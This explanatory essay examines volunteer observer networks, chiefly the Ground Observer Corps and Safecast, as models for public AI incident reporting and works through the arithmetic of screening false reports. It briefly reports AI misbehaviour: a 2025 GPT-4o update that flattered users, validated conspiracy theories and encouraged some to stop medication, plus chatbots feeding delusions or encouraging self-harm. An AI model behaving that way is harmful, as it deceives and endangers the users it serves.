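# Volunteer observer networks as precedents for public reporting of AI incidents, and how to filter false reports

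## Public reporting networks and the problem of false reports

A public reporting network collects accounts from many people who happen to be in a position to see something, and passes the useful ones to somebody who can respond. Examples include the American plane spotters of the Second World War and the early Cold War, the volunteers who measured radiation in Japan after the Fukushima accident, and drivers who flag road hazards on a phone app. The observers watch for different things, but the networks are nearly always organised the same way. Many observers, most with little or no training, fill in a fixed form so that their accounts can be compared. People or software make the comparison, and the useful reports go to someone with the power to act, such as an air defence command or a health agency.

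A report is one person's unchecked account of something observed. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Several reports may describe the same incident, and many reports don't describe an incident.

### Why people want such a network for AI

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides incident reporting into three kinds. Mandatory reporting requires organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Voluntary reporting invites individuals and groups to report, often under published guidelines and usually to an agency or a professional body. Citizen reporting comes from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations. The last two kinds overlap, but a pilot who describes a near miss to the Aviation Safety Reporting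 System, which NASA runs for the American aviation regulator, is a voluntary reporter, while a driver who tells the road-safety regulator about a defective tire is a citizen reporter. Where there is a duty to report, it nearly always falls on companies. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), users and the public may have permission to report but typically have no obligation to.

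Mandatory reporting does produce more reports. New York State, which requires hospitals to report, recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. The Joint Commission, a hospital accreditation body, collected 176 from the same state over a similar period through its national voluntary scheme. Dixon and Frase treat the gap as a warning against relying on volunteers. The gap probably exaggerates the weakness of voluntary reporting, because the Joint Commission asked only about events that ended in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, which are a small share of what goes wrong in a hospital. Still, voluntary reporting should not be expected to give a complete count.

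The case for public reporting is that it can capture incidents that legal reporting duties miss. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide lay outside any incident reporting framework. Legal duties also tend to apply only to serious harm, while most of the events worth learning from do no harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) makes this point by citing a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and the user ignores it, there is no injury or news story, and the user may be the only person who knows.

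Developers cannot find every problem themselves, especially once people use a system in settings its makers never considered. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for wanting reports from users. The best-known example comes from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT. Users found that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything. It validated conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught the problem before release, but it noticed after enough people complained online about the same thing, and it withdrew the update about a week later.

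Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, think this was partly luck. The fault affected nearly everybody and produced funny or alarming screenshots, so word of it spread. Reddit threads from around the same time described people whose long conversations with ChatGPT had fed severe delusions, but those threads prompted no response like the rollback, partly because the problem was harder to fix. Dai and colleagues suspect that the format also mattered, because each thread told one person's story and nothing on the platform combined them. They propose a standing mechanism, much like the older observer networks, in which affected people send reports about a particular system, an administrator aggregates them over time, and certain results in the aggregate trigger action.

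### Four kinds of bad report

Anyone can send a report to an open network, so some reports are useless or harmful. Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, are a fair sample of what to expect. *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, by the news site FedScoop, describes about 200 complaints about AI companies that FedScoop obtained from the FTC's complaints database. FedScoop could not verify any of them.

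Some of the complainants had confused xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with cryptocurrency services they were unhappy with. They may well have lost money, but their central claim, that xAI was responsible, was false.

Invented reports are rarer in the published examples and more troublesome. On June 18, 2024, a post on X appeared to expose a Russian propaganda account that had run out of GPT-4o credits and accidentally published an error message, which included instructions in Russian to argue for Donald Trump. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) explains that the message could not have come from the company's models because its code was invalid and it got the model's name wrong. Somebody had apparently written it by hand. Any programmer could have spotted the invalid code, but only OpenAI could look up what the person behind the account had really generated, which was quarrelsome replies on subjects from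 fantasy gaming to the shape of the Earth. The original post drew five reposts, while posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. Those posts all repeated one source, so their number was no evidence that it was right, and corroboration would have required a source that did not depend on the first report.

A duplicate is a further report of an incident that the network already has on file. In September 2023 the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies mainly on news stories, held 2,813 reports of 547 incidents, by Dixon and Frase's count. Reports are matched to incidents by hand, which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) identifies as a bottleneck as the number of reports grows. Duplicates do harm when a network counts each one as a new incident, but otherwise they can be very useful. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which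 air traffic staff supplied 7% of the regulator's reports and added information to another 7% that other people had already sent in. The term "duplicate" is harder to apply to AI incidents, because two people rarely see the same private chat in the way they might see the same plane. The complaints about GPT-4o described many separate conversations, but they stemmed from one faulty update.

A report can be true but irrelevant to the network that receives it. One customer told the FTC about paying $100 a month for a plan with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and getting cut off after a few responses. If that is accurate, it is a legitimate grievance about advertising, and the FTC is a sensible place to send it. But a network looking for dangerous behaviour by AI systems has no use for it, just as the plane spotters' superiors had no use for an accurate sighting of a friendly aircraft. Wei and Heim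 warn that product complaints can also overwhelm a system meant for safety problems. The 93 FTC complaints about ChatGPT that Gizmodo obtained included both difficulty with cancelling a subscription and accounts of mental illness.

A report is false only if its central claim is untrue, whether the reporter was honestly mistaken or made it up. Real complaints can be hard to classify this way. One ChatGPT user wrote to the FTC after losing access through a computer's web browser while ChatGPT still worked on the phone, and insisted, "This is not a technical glitch." The user may really have lost access, even if they were wrong to think they were being deliberately persecuted. If a form asked separately what happened and why the reporter thinks it happened, a screener could keep the first answer and doubt the second.

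### Anonymous, pseudonymous and confidential reports

Whether a screener can go back and ask a question depends on who knows the reporter's identity.

- In anonymous reporting, nobody except the reporter knows who sent the report.
- In pseudonymous reporting, the reporter uses a lasting invented name, so that the network can connect one person's reports without learning who the person is.
- In confidential reporting, the network knows who the reporter is and keeps that from everyone else.

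Wei and Heim find that fear of being identified is a primary reason people don't report, and that it persists even in systems that promise anonymity. Anonymity also makes follow-up difficult or impossible. NASA's aviation reporting system is confidential instead, and it removes identifying details before sharing anything. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway system based on the same model attracted only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies, so confidentiality alone does not guarantee participation.

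### Why good screening can still pass mostly false reports

Screening means deciding which reports to pass on, hold or reject. Its results depend heavily on how many of the incoming reports are genuine, which the screeners do not control.

In a hypothetical example, an AI reporting line receives 10,000 reports, of which 200 are genuine and 9,800 are false. (Real networks also receive duplicates and irrelevant reports, but this example omits them to simplify the arithmetic.) The base rate, the share of incoming reports that are genuine before any screening, is 2%. Screeners pass 90% of the genuine reports and 5% of the false ones, so 180 genuine reports and 490 false ones get through. Precision, the share of passed reports that are genuine, is 180 out of 670, or about 27%. The miss rate, the share of genuine reports that screeners reject, is 20 out of 200, or 10%.

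Write b for the base rate, g for the share of genuine reports that pass, and f for the share of false reports that pass. Then:

precision = (b × g) ÷ (b × g + (1 − b) × f)

miss rate = 1 − g

With the numbers above, precision is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), which gives the same 27%. The formula is Bayes' theorem, and *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) derives it for medical tests, where precision is called positive predictive value.

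Most people greatly overestimate the chance that a positive test for a rare condition is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example, breast cancer screening. If a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women have cancer, then only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians get this wrong too, often by giving the test's detection rate as the answer. Axelsson (2000), writing on computer security, uses an example with a rarer disease. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

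The invented example has one genuine report for every 49 false ones. A genuine report is 18 times as likely to pass screening as a false one (90% against 5%), so the odds that a passed report is genuine are 18 to 49. For even odds, a genuine report would have to be 49 times as likely to pass, which means that screeners who still passed 90% of genuine reports would have to pass fewer than one false report in 54. Precision also depends on the base rate, even when the screeners' accuracy stays the same. It would be 82% if 20% of reports were genuine, but if somebody added another 10,000 false reports to the original example, it would fall to about 15%.

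The obvious remedy is to be stricter. Here is the same invented batch under four levels of strictness:

| Screening | Genuine reports passed | False reports passed | Precision | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (98% of genuine, 20% of false) | 196 | 1,960 | 9% | 2% |
| As above (90% and 5%) | 180 | 490 | 27% | 10% |
| Strict (70% and 1%) | 140 | 98 | 59% | 30% |
| Very strict (30% and 0.1%) | 60 | about 10 | 86% | 70% |

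Precision rises down the table, and so does the miss rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off in a model that flags a person only after a minimum number of suspicious attributes match. As the minimum rises, false alarms fall very quickly, but beyond a certain point the system starts to miss real targets, and precision levels off or improves more slowly. In theory, precision can be nearly perfect, but at a threshold so high that the system flags almost nobody. Requiring more of the same evidence only moves a network down the table. To lower both kinds of error at once, it needs better evidence, or several stages of screening that each add better evidence.

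Accepted false reports are easier to notice than rejected genuine ones, because whoever receives the 490 false reports will soon spot them and complain. The 20 lost genuine reports are among 9,330 rejected ones. If a manager rechecked 100 of those at random, there would be about a four in five chance of finding none of the 20, so a network can easily come to believe that it misses nothing.

No one running a real network knows the base rate either, and the number of reports is a poor guide to it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines how readily people report, how widely they use the system and how often each use does harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Because some of the 2025 entries described whole groups of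 cases, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

### Four questions for comparing networks

1. How do reports arrive? People tend to complain to whoever is nearest. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider and only 10% a government agency. The form matters as well. Among the 12 AI reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, the number of required fields ran from 4 to about 20, and every extra field helps the screener while giving the reporter another reason to give up.

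2. How does the network screen them? It may rely on trained staff, on other volunteers, on software or on a comparison with outside records, and it may do this before anyone acts on a report or only afterwards.

3. How well did the screening work? A full answer needs both precision and the miss rate, and the miss rate is available only if someone went back to the rejected reports or had an independent record of what really happened.

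4. What do reporters reveal about themselves? A plane spotter gave away a location. A person reporting a chatbot may have to hand over a private conversation, and only 3 of those 12 AI systems let the sender stay anonymous.

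## The Ground Observer Corps, 1941 to 1959

The Ground Observer Corps was a network of American civilians who watched the sky for enemy bombers and telephoned their sightings to the military. The wartime corps grew quickly after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, stopped operating full-time in October 1943 and closed in May 1944. The Air Force revived it in 1950 to watch for Soviet bombers and disbanded it permanently on January 31, 1959. *The History of the Ground Observer Corps* (Volan, 1968), written for the Air Defense Command, which ran the later corps, covers both periods and describes how badly parts of the corps worked.

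The wartime observers saw no enemy aircraft, according to Volan, and observers in the 1950s mostly reported ordinary friendly traffic. Enemy bombers never came, so the base rate of the attacks the corps was meant to detect was zero. Its daily work could show how many irrelevant reports got past the screeners, but not whether the corps would notice an attack. To test that, the Air Force had to fly its own planes past the observers and see who called.

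### From the telephone to the filter board

A volunteer in New England who saw a plane in 1942 would pick up the telephone, say "Army Flash" to the operator and give the code name of her post. The operator would connect her at once to a plotter at the filter center, which collected reports from all the posts in its area. She would then describe the plane in a fixed order. Phillips (2021), in *Operation Skywatch*, gives an example from the 1950s, when the opening words had become "aircraft flash". The observer stated the number and kind of aircraft, height, any delay in reporting, direction from the post and heading.

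In the army trial of January 1941 that Volan describes, the plotter worked at a large map table called the filter board, putting down colored markers for the number of aircraft, their type and their estimated altitude. Once there were enough markers for one flight, a filterer judged them together and replaced them with a single arrow and a few cards. A teller passed this summary to the information center, where officers made the final evaluation, decided whether to send fighters and issued any air raid warning. The filter center did not pass on reports that looked insignificant. In an exercise the summer before, staff had written down each message and sent it to the plotters by runner. The 1941 design saved time by putting the observer directly on the line with the plotter.

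The system needed more than one report of each plane. The first call gave a position and a rough description. A second call, from the next post along, corroborated the first and showed which way the plane was going, and the time between the two calls gave its speed. Planners wanted at least one post in every 36 square miles, or about one every six miles, so that a new post would pick up a plane before the last one lost it. They had seen the problem with wider gaps in a 1933 exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, where the observers stood in bands about 25 miles apart and the bombers changed course between the bands (DeGering, 2018, *Radar Contact!*).

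A post also needed a telephone, so planners asked the telephone companies to take maps ruled into one-mile squares and mark the squares that had one. Some of the marked telephones turned out not to exist, some were on party lines shared with neighbors, and some were in places with too few people to keep watch.

The British Observer Corps, which the Americans had studied closely, was much faster. It entered the war in 1939 with more than 1,000 posts and about 30,000 observers, most of them part-time and unpaid. Volan reports that it often handled a million reports in 24 hours and took less than 40 seconds, on average, to get one from the post to Fighter Command. In Operation LOOKOUT, an American exercise of September 1949, volunteers at 566 posts made 29,473 calls over 44 hours, and the average report took 116.5 seconds to get from the sighting to the filter board. The British were handling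 about 60 times as many reports an hour from roughly twice as many posts, though they were tracking heavy wartime traffic. A bomber flying at 300 miles an hour covers a little over three miles in 40 seconds and almost ten in 116.5. The American time also covers less of the process, since a report on the filter board had not yet reached anyone who could send up a fighter. Some later drills were even slower. Smithsonian magazine's *Oldies and Oddities* describes exercises before mid-1952 in which reports took ten minutes or more just to reach the filter center.

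Telephone connections probably accounted for much of the difference. Each British plotter had a telephone link to a cluster of only two or three posts, while most American calls went through the public exchange and competed for the lines into the filter center.

### Volunteers trained by mail

Nobody knows how many people served as observers during the war. National figures run from 500,000 to 1,500,000, and Volan calls them unreliable. The same history gives regional counts of 300,000 observers on the Atlantic coast, 150,000 on the Pacific and, a year later, 51,000 on the Gulf, which add up to the bottom of that range. Yet an estimate of how many volunteers would need help with transport put 600,000 in the East alone. Part of the problem is that a name on a roster could represent very little service. Planners had allowed for about 16 observers at each post, but people had less time to give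 than expected, and some posts had 100 names on the roster.

The Cold War figures have the same problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ground Observer Corps* (2006) gives a figure of more than 800,000 volunteers, but that covers everyone who served over the years. Volan puts enrollment at about 388,000 in 1956, when the number of posts peaked at 17,000. In 1954, the Air Force considered only 100,000 of 355,000 enrolled volunteers active.

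The military had few instructors to spare in 1941, so it trained the observers by mail. More than 10,000 of them took part in the January trial, at some 700 posts, and it showed how little they had learned. They reported friendly and civilian aircraft as enemy bombers, misjudged altitudes and missed planes above 10,000 feet. Other reports were decent observations in the wrong terms. One observer called a blimp "one submarine flying high." Another thought that the P-38, a fighter with two tail booms, looked like "two planes with their arms around each other." A third described an aircraft with "raglan sleeves, flared bodice and a nipped-in waist." A plotter who knew planes might well have recognized the P-38, but the third description was too vague to identify the aircraft.

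Training improved once instructors taught in person. In the spring of 1942 the army began sending squads around the eastern posts, and in November it began stationing "sector sergeants" in western towns. The sergeants visited up to six posts a day with slides and films. By the fall of 1943, an estimated 45% of the observers in the New York wing had finished a course in aircraft recognition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, instructors at first taught people to memorize wings, engine, fuselage and tail separately, but later decided that teaching the overall shape worked better. Some of the training had to start over in the 1950s. Frank Sutter, who watched from a YMCA roof in Akron, Ohio, at 15, told the magazine that the training was minimal and that the plastic gauge for estimating altitude was hard to use.

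It is unclear whether observers' mistakes ever set off a serious false alarm. The best-known American false alarm of the war came in February 1942, when anti-aircraft guns in Los Angeles fired at a nonexistent air raid. Volan's history does not discuss the incident, so it cannot show whether volunteers contributed to it. It does record that California's observers had not held a single exercise when the war began, because the attack on Pearl Harbor came four days before their first one. That lack of practice makes mistaken reports plausible, but it is not evidence that the observers made any that night.

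### Too many true reports

As the war went on, accurate reports became a problem too. So many pilots were training over the United States that observers' calls about them jammed the telephone lines into the filter centers. Each report of a friendly training plane also took up a plotter's time, as a report of an enemy bomber would have.

To report only hostile aircraft, many thousands of part-time volunteers had to learn to tell friend from foe, so the fighter commands worked toward this goal in steps. In July 1943 the command on the East Coast began to require observers to report aircraft by type wherever possible. Observers also received lists of common types they should not report, such as the AT-6 trainer, and posts near Philadelphia and Washington stopped reporting flights around the airports.

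The number of calls fell, but the ground observer section in New York complained that the lists confused people and made them less efficient. The corps went on standby before anyone could settle the matter. Omitting reports also does harm that is very hard to measure. If an observer mistakes an enemy plane for an AT-6 and doesn't report it, the filter center can't catch the error because it has no report to recheck.

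The same trouble returned in the 1950s. On July 14, 1952, the Air Force began Operation SKYWATCH, which put observer posts in all or part of 27 states on 24-hour duty to detect bombers flying too low for radar. Observers in the Northeast had orders to report every aircraft with more than one engine, even though traffic there was so heavy that the Air Defense Command had given up trying to identify it. Filter centers in the region passed tracks to military controllers who had no duty to act on them.

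The command next tried to fix the problem by varying the reporting rules by place. It drew perimeter zones around important targets, wide enough for two to four posts to see the same incoming plane. Posts in a zone reported all traffic heading for the target, while posts elsewhere reported only formations and aircraft with three or more engines. The zones were in operation throughout SKYWATCH by July 1953. Commanders in the East, where many targets lay well inland, were enthusiastic. Those in the West pointed out that most of their targets were near the coast and that observers could not be posted in the Pacific to complete a ring around them. A western study later that year found that the zones were too narrow and that the corps was still sending an overtaxed radar network far too many tracks of obviously friendly planes. Major General Walter Todd, who commanded air defense in the West,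 called the corps useless in peacetime.

In a trial at the Sacramento filter center, staff set up a telephone line on which an operator could listen to military controllers talking with the civil air traffic centers, which held pilots' flight plans. If a track from the observers matched a plan, the filter center treated the plane as friendly and did not pass the track on. This was better than a list of exempt types because flight plans were independent of the observers' reports, so a match helped confirm that the plane was the one expected.

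The Air Defense Command liked the results and wanted identification sections in its eastern filter centers as well. The eastern commanders objected that a filter center might clear a hostile aircraft as friendly. The objection was reasonable, because a match shows only that some plane is roughly where a known flight should be, and a bomber could be there too. Clearing a bomber is also a far worse error than passing on an airliner, since the first could lead to the loss of a city and the second wastes a controller's time. But controllers can also miss a bomber among too many friendly tracks, and those in the west were already complaining about the number they received. The Air Defense Command overruled the objection. Volan gives no figure for how often matches turned out to be wrong, which one would need to judge the decision.

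Many private pilots did not have to file flight plans, so their planes still appeared on the board unexplained. Operation SKYLARK, which began by 1955, let them volunteer this information. Before a flight, a pilot said "Aircraft Flash SKYLARK" to the telephone operator, who connected the call to the nearest filter center. The pilot then described the planned flight. Volan mentions no check on who was calling, so the filter center could have dismissed a real observation because of an unverified call.

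### Staging an attack

The first test of SKYWATCH was Operation BLUEBIRD, in the second half of 1952. A B-29 bomber flew from the East Coast to the West Coast and back at about 1,000 feet, and half of the posts along its route reported it, fewer than the Air Force had hoped. The other half sent nothing, so their failure does not count toward the miss rate, and reviewing rejected reports would not have revealed it. The Air Force discovered the failure only because it knew where the plane had flown. Operators of an AI reporting line could plant test reports for a similar purpose.

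Some rough arithmetic shows what a 50% reporting rate would mean for a perimeter zone. Assume that each post has an even chance of reporting a plane, whatever its neighbors do:

| Posts that could see the plane | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 69% |

The last column matters more, because it takes two reports to work out a plane's heading and speed. In reality the failures were not independent. The regional headquarters blamed them on thin air traffic in Montana, the Dakotas and Minnesota, where volunteers saw so few planes that they lost interest. Coverage was presumably much weaker than the table shows on some stretches of the route, and stronger on others.

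A nationwide test called SKYSCAN followed at the end of May 1954. The analysts thought the corps could contribute substantially, especially by detecting low-flying planes and by counting engines in daylight, which radar could not do. But the observers made many reporting errors, the filter centers combined the reports poorly, and the average track was too short to guide a fighter to its target.

The analysts also found strong evidence that posts listed as manned were empty. The Air Force wanted 16 manned posts per 1,000 square miles (one per 62.5 square miles), already much thinner than the wartime standard. The East, the best region, had 7.1 (one per 141). Ordinary operations could easily hide this shortfall, because the filter center received no calls from either an empty post or a quiet one. One post kept watch from the start of SKYWATCH to the end of 1952 without seeing a single aircraft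 to report. Telephone traffic alone could distinguish it from an empty post only if someone sent over a plane that its observers should have seen.

The planted event has to resemble the real one, which was hard for the Air Force to arrange. It wanted bombers from the Strategic Air Command but had great difficulty getting them, and usually had to use its own fighters. In SKYSCAN 1955 the jets flew too high for the observers to see, so the exercise showed little about how the corps would have done against a low-flying bomber. A series of low-altitude tests in the East, which began in March of that year, was more relevant. These tests showed an immense improvement over two years, though the shortage of observers was still a serious obstacle. According to Smithsonian magazine, the military also sometimes sent planes through unannounced. Unannounced flights are a fairer test of an ordinary day,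 since volunteers who know that an exercise is coming are more likely to turn up.

The observers' best result came from Canada, which had its own corps on the American model. In December 1955 a Canadian observer's report set off the continent-wide exercise CRACKERJACK. Air & Space Forces Magazine, apparently describing the same exercise, reports that the Canadian observers gave warning about three hours before more sophisticated sources did. Early warning was the observers' job, though one success can't establish a detection rate.

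In 1956 analysts at Air Defense Command headquarters examined what happened to everyday reports. Only 21% of SKYWATCH posts were in areas where the military had to identify aircraft. Even there, controllers used few of the reports they received because most tracks consisted of a single report and so gave no speed or heading, even though the network was designed to corroborate sightings.

That March, the command had told filter centers to open a track on a single report if the plane was in a new buffer zone along the coast or border and seemed to be heading inland. The order makes sense if the main worry is missing a bomber, but it also lowered the standard of evidence for the kind of report controllers were finding hard to use.

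By February 1957 the Air Force was embarrassed enough to ask its air division commanders whether they needed the corps to supplement their electronic defenses. Five said it was necessary, seven said it was not needed at all, and seven said it was useful only in an emergency.

### Boredom, turnover and lost anonymity

Many people volunteered after Pearl Harbor, then gradually quit as an attack came to seem unlikely. The work was monotonous, especially where few planes flew, and the corps could not penalize anyone for missing a shift. Some rural observers had to travel as much as 30 miles to their posts, using rationed gasoline and tires. In the 1950s, night shifts and winter weather also led volunteers to quit.

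Some officers wanted to pay the wartime observers, partly because the threat of losing pay might impose discipline. The army concluded that paying them would cost too much and that a low wage would not attract the right people. Discipline might not have helped anyway. When the British replaced their police observers with soldiers in 1916, the experiment failed and the police soon returned. The police seem to have been more used to working alone without supervision.

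Observers in very quiet areas got bored, so the Air Defense Command let commanders there authorize reports of every kind of aircraft, relevant or not, even though the filter centers needed fewer reports. Other measures to keep observers interested did less harm. Reporting aircraft by type raised morale during the war, no doubt because it was more challenging, and in 1951 the western command arranged extra flights for observers to practice on. Telling observers the results of their work would also have helped. In the central states, a number of volunteers resigned after every test when they did not hear the results, and commanders sometimes refused requests for information on security grounds.

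Turnover was high in the filter centers as well. In wartime New York, about as many people resigned as signed up. The army tried to fix this in 1942 by bringing in members of the Women's Army Auxiliary Corps. The centers became more efficient, but many civilian volunteers resented the newcomers and quit, some before the women arrived. When the army withdrew most of the women in 1943, it had a severe shortage of volunteers.

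The military chose filter-center staff more carefully than observers. It interviewed and investigated staff before training them, and guarded the centers' entrances at all hours. Rules issued in May 1943 required staff to be citizens, be at least 18 years old, and pass a loyalty investigation. Becoming an observer was easier, and convicts at Folsom Prison in California ran a post in both periods. The difference makes sense, whether or not anyone planned it, because neighboring posts would fail to confirm a false plane reported by a dishonest observer, while a dishonest filterer could remove a real plane that several posts had reported.

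Nobody in the corps was anonymous. Chief observers recruited their own staff and sent their details through the state authorities to the military. Each call began with the post's code name, so a plotter knew where a report came from even without the observer's name. This made it possible to send an instructor to a post that kept making mistakes. The lack of anonymity seems to have bothered nobody. Volan records complaints about gasoline, telephone bills and meals, but none about privacy, and the corps publicized its members in magazines and gave them medals. Observers had little to hide, since a report revealed only that somebody at a known post had seen a plane.

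Volan also describes no case of an observer inventing a sighting. Observers were not anonymous, they had little to gain from inventing a plane, and neighboring posts could contradict a false report within minutes. The history can't show which of these mattered.

### Why the Air Force closed the corps

General Frederic Smith, the main champion of SKYWATCH, wanted to keep the corps for as long as the country faced a threat from the air. He argued that radar could not reliably detect low-flying bombers, while people on the ground could see or hear them, and that the observers would still be there if an enemy jammed or sabotaged the electronics. The corps was also cheap. In April 1956 Smith estimated that extending 24-hour duty to the rest of the country would cost $3.5 million. That February, General Nathan Twining, the head of the Air Force, had told a congressional committee that radar was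 not very effective below about one mile, and that observers had to cover that airspace until new radars could.

The Air Force turned down Smith's expansion and began to cut back. New "gap-filler" radars were expected to cover low altitudes, and chains of radars across Canada and the Arctic would warn of bombers long before they reached the United States. Jets flew too high and too fast for people to follow. Ballistic missiles, which observers could do nothing about, were beginning to replace bombers as the expected threat. Money was short, and one proposal was to put the whole corps on reserve, which was expected to save $800,000 in communications costs. The observers' performance also counted against them. Major General Hugh Parker, who had taken over the western command, wrote in February 1958 that their information had been neither timely nor accurate enough for the air defense system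 to act on.

Smith was right about the gap in the radar. In May 1957 the Air Force's vice chief of staff wrote that Soviet bombers would be able to fly in low until the mid-1960s, and that the corps was still making a significant contribution. BLUEBIRD tested almost exactly this danger, and half of the posts noticed. That may be good enough for a first warning, as the Canadian observers showed.

But a warning is useful only if somebody can distinguish it from reports of ordinary traffic. That was feasible along a quiet border, where staff could check the few passing planes against flight plans, but hopeless in the heavy traffic over the Northeast. Darkness was another weakness. Twining maintained that observers could hear planes at night, but the western analysts of 1953 thought the corps performed so poorly at night and in winter that it should be on standby except in summer daylight. An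 attacker could presumably have chosen to come at night or in winter. The evidence supports keeping a line of observers along the coasts and borders until the new radars worked, but not asking people in the interior to watch around the clock for planes that nobody was going to identify.

The Air Force came to much the same view, and in 1957 it cut 24-hour duty back toward the edges of the country. At the start of 1958 it put the entire corps on reserve. Smith had argued that a reserve was useless because the volunteers could never reach their posts in time. But most of the commanders polled in 1957 thought 30 minutes to an hour of notice would be enough, and by then the radar line across Canada could give that much on the northern route. The reservists had nothing to do, however, and Parker reported growing indifference and resentment among them within weeks. The Air Force closed the corps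 a year later.

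## Safecast: volunteers measuring radiation after Fukushima

Safecast is a volunteer organization that maps radiation using portable detectors. It began in Japan in March 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The detectors save each measurement with the time and place. Volunteers therefore supply a record rather than a judgment, unlike plane spotters, who had to identify an aircraft and guess its height before calling the filter center. A saved log can similarly provide a record of what a chatbot wrote. Safecast reviewers still have to decide whether the detector worked and whether the volunteer used it properly.

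In the weeks after the accident, people in Japan had little reliable information about the radiation around them. Abe (2014), in *Safecast or the Production of Collective Intelligence on Radiation Risks after 3.11*, recounts that the science ministry was slow to put its radiation maps online and that experts contradicted each other. One professor told people in Fukushima that radiation would not affect those who were smiling, while another academic urged the government to evacuate the whole prefecture. Safecast's future founders, Sean Bonner, Joi Ito and Pieter Franken, decided to build Geiger counters with Tokyo Hacker Space, a club of programmers, engineers and hobbyists. Buying enough counters would have been difficult because, according to Safecast's *Frequently Asked Questions*, demand rose so sharply that reputable manufacturers had a backlog of more than a year, and the number of badly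 made devices on the market grew.

### How the bGeigie works

Safecast's standard detector is the bGeigie. The first ones were the size of a suitcase, but in 2013 Safecast released the bGeigie Nano, a kit about the size of a lunchbox that volunteers buy and assemble themselves. It cost around $600 in 2019. It contains a GPS receiver and a Geiger tube, which produces an electrical pulse when radiation passes through it.

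The volunteer usually fixes the bGeigie to the outside of a car window and drives. The device saves the radiation count, its position and the time to a memory card every five seconds, or about every 56 meters at 40 kilometers an hour. Afterwards the volunteer uploads the log file through a Safecast account. The uploaded log is the equivalent of a report in the other networks, though a single log can contain thousands of readings.

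Safecast stores the original counts per minute and converts them to microsieverts per hour, a measure of the dose a person would receive, only when it draws the map. Anyone who finds a better conversion can therefore apply it to the old readings. *Anomaly detection for volunteered geographic information* (Xin, 2021) equates one microsievert per hour with 334 counts per minute.

The kit made it possible to collect far more data. Safecast had more than 10 million readings by January 2014 and 150 million by August 2020. It attributes about 90% of its data to the most active 10% of its volunteers. *The Safecast Report* (Brown, Franken and colleagues, 2017) estimated that about 3,000 people had taken measurements, but could not give an exact count because many volunteers shared devices and accounts. Of the more than 1,000 accounts, 12 had each logged over a million readings.

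### What can still go wrong

The detector is accurate enough to distinguish a contaminated street from an ordinary one. Safecast's *About Calibration and the bGeigie Nano* gives a typical error of 10% and a maximum of 15%, and cites tests by laboratories in the United States, Germany, Austria and Japan. If the true level were 0.30 microsieverts per hour, an error of up to 15% would give a reading between about 0.26 and 0.35.

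Safecast acknowledges that human error usually matters more than differences between devices. In *Safecast*, the radiation-protection specialists Kuča, Helebrant and Bossew (2021) write that errors can come from the detector's height above the ground, the angle at which the volunteer holds it, and anything that blocks radiation, such as a car or the volunteer's own body. They found that volunteers often did not follow the instructions. When they wrote the paper, the specialists were deliberately mishandling detectors to measure the resulting error.

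Safecast tells volunteers to measure about one meter above the ground and to keep the detector outside the car, because the car's body blocks some of the radiation. If a volunteer takes the bGeigie out of its plastic case, it also detects beta radiation from cesium, which raises the count. The figure on the map would then be too high unless someone marked the reading as a beta measurement.

Safecast expects its map to become more accurate as different volunteers measure the same places again. Repeated measurements reduce random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not errors that most people make in the same direction. If many volunteers carry the detector against their bodies, the average will stay too low no matter how many people measure the same place.

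An instrument doesn't prevent fraud either, since somebody could hold a radioactive object against the detector or edit the log file before uploading it. But in the disputes about delayed uploads on Safecast's user forum, people discuss faulty GPS, missing details and naturally radioactive stone, and nobody accuses a volunteer of inventing data.

### Five rules, then a person

For years, volunteer moderators checked every upload by hand. Brown and colleagues reported that this typically took about 24 hours in 2017. By April 2019, the volunteer who started the forum thread *Large backlog* (2019) counted more than 450 logs awaiting approval, including some they had submitted almost three months earlier. Bonner replied that the total was misleading because some users uploaded over 100 logs at once. Safecast planned to have software approve routine uploads rather than add moderators, but still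 needed a programmer to write it.

The software was in use by the time Xin described it. It approves an upload automatically if it passes five rules:

1. None of the radiation readings is zero.
2. No reading is above 120 counts per minute, or about 0.36 microsieverts per hour, unless the volunteer was measuring cosmic radiation.
3. The GPS data meet a minimum standard of validity.
4. The device contributes frequently and already has more than 10 approved uploads.
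5. Moderators have not rejected any upload from the device in the past year.

An upload that fails any of these rules goes to a moderator, who can approve or reject it. This review is essential because the second rule stops the readings that people most need to know about. A high count may come from a broken detector or from contaminated ground, and no one can tell which from the number alone.

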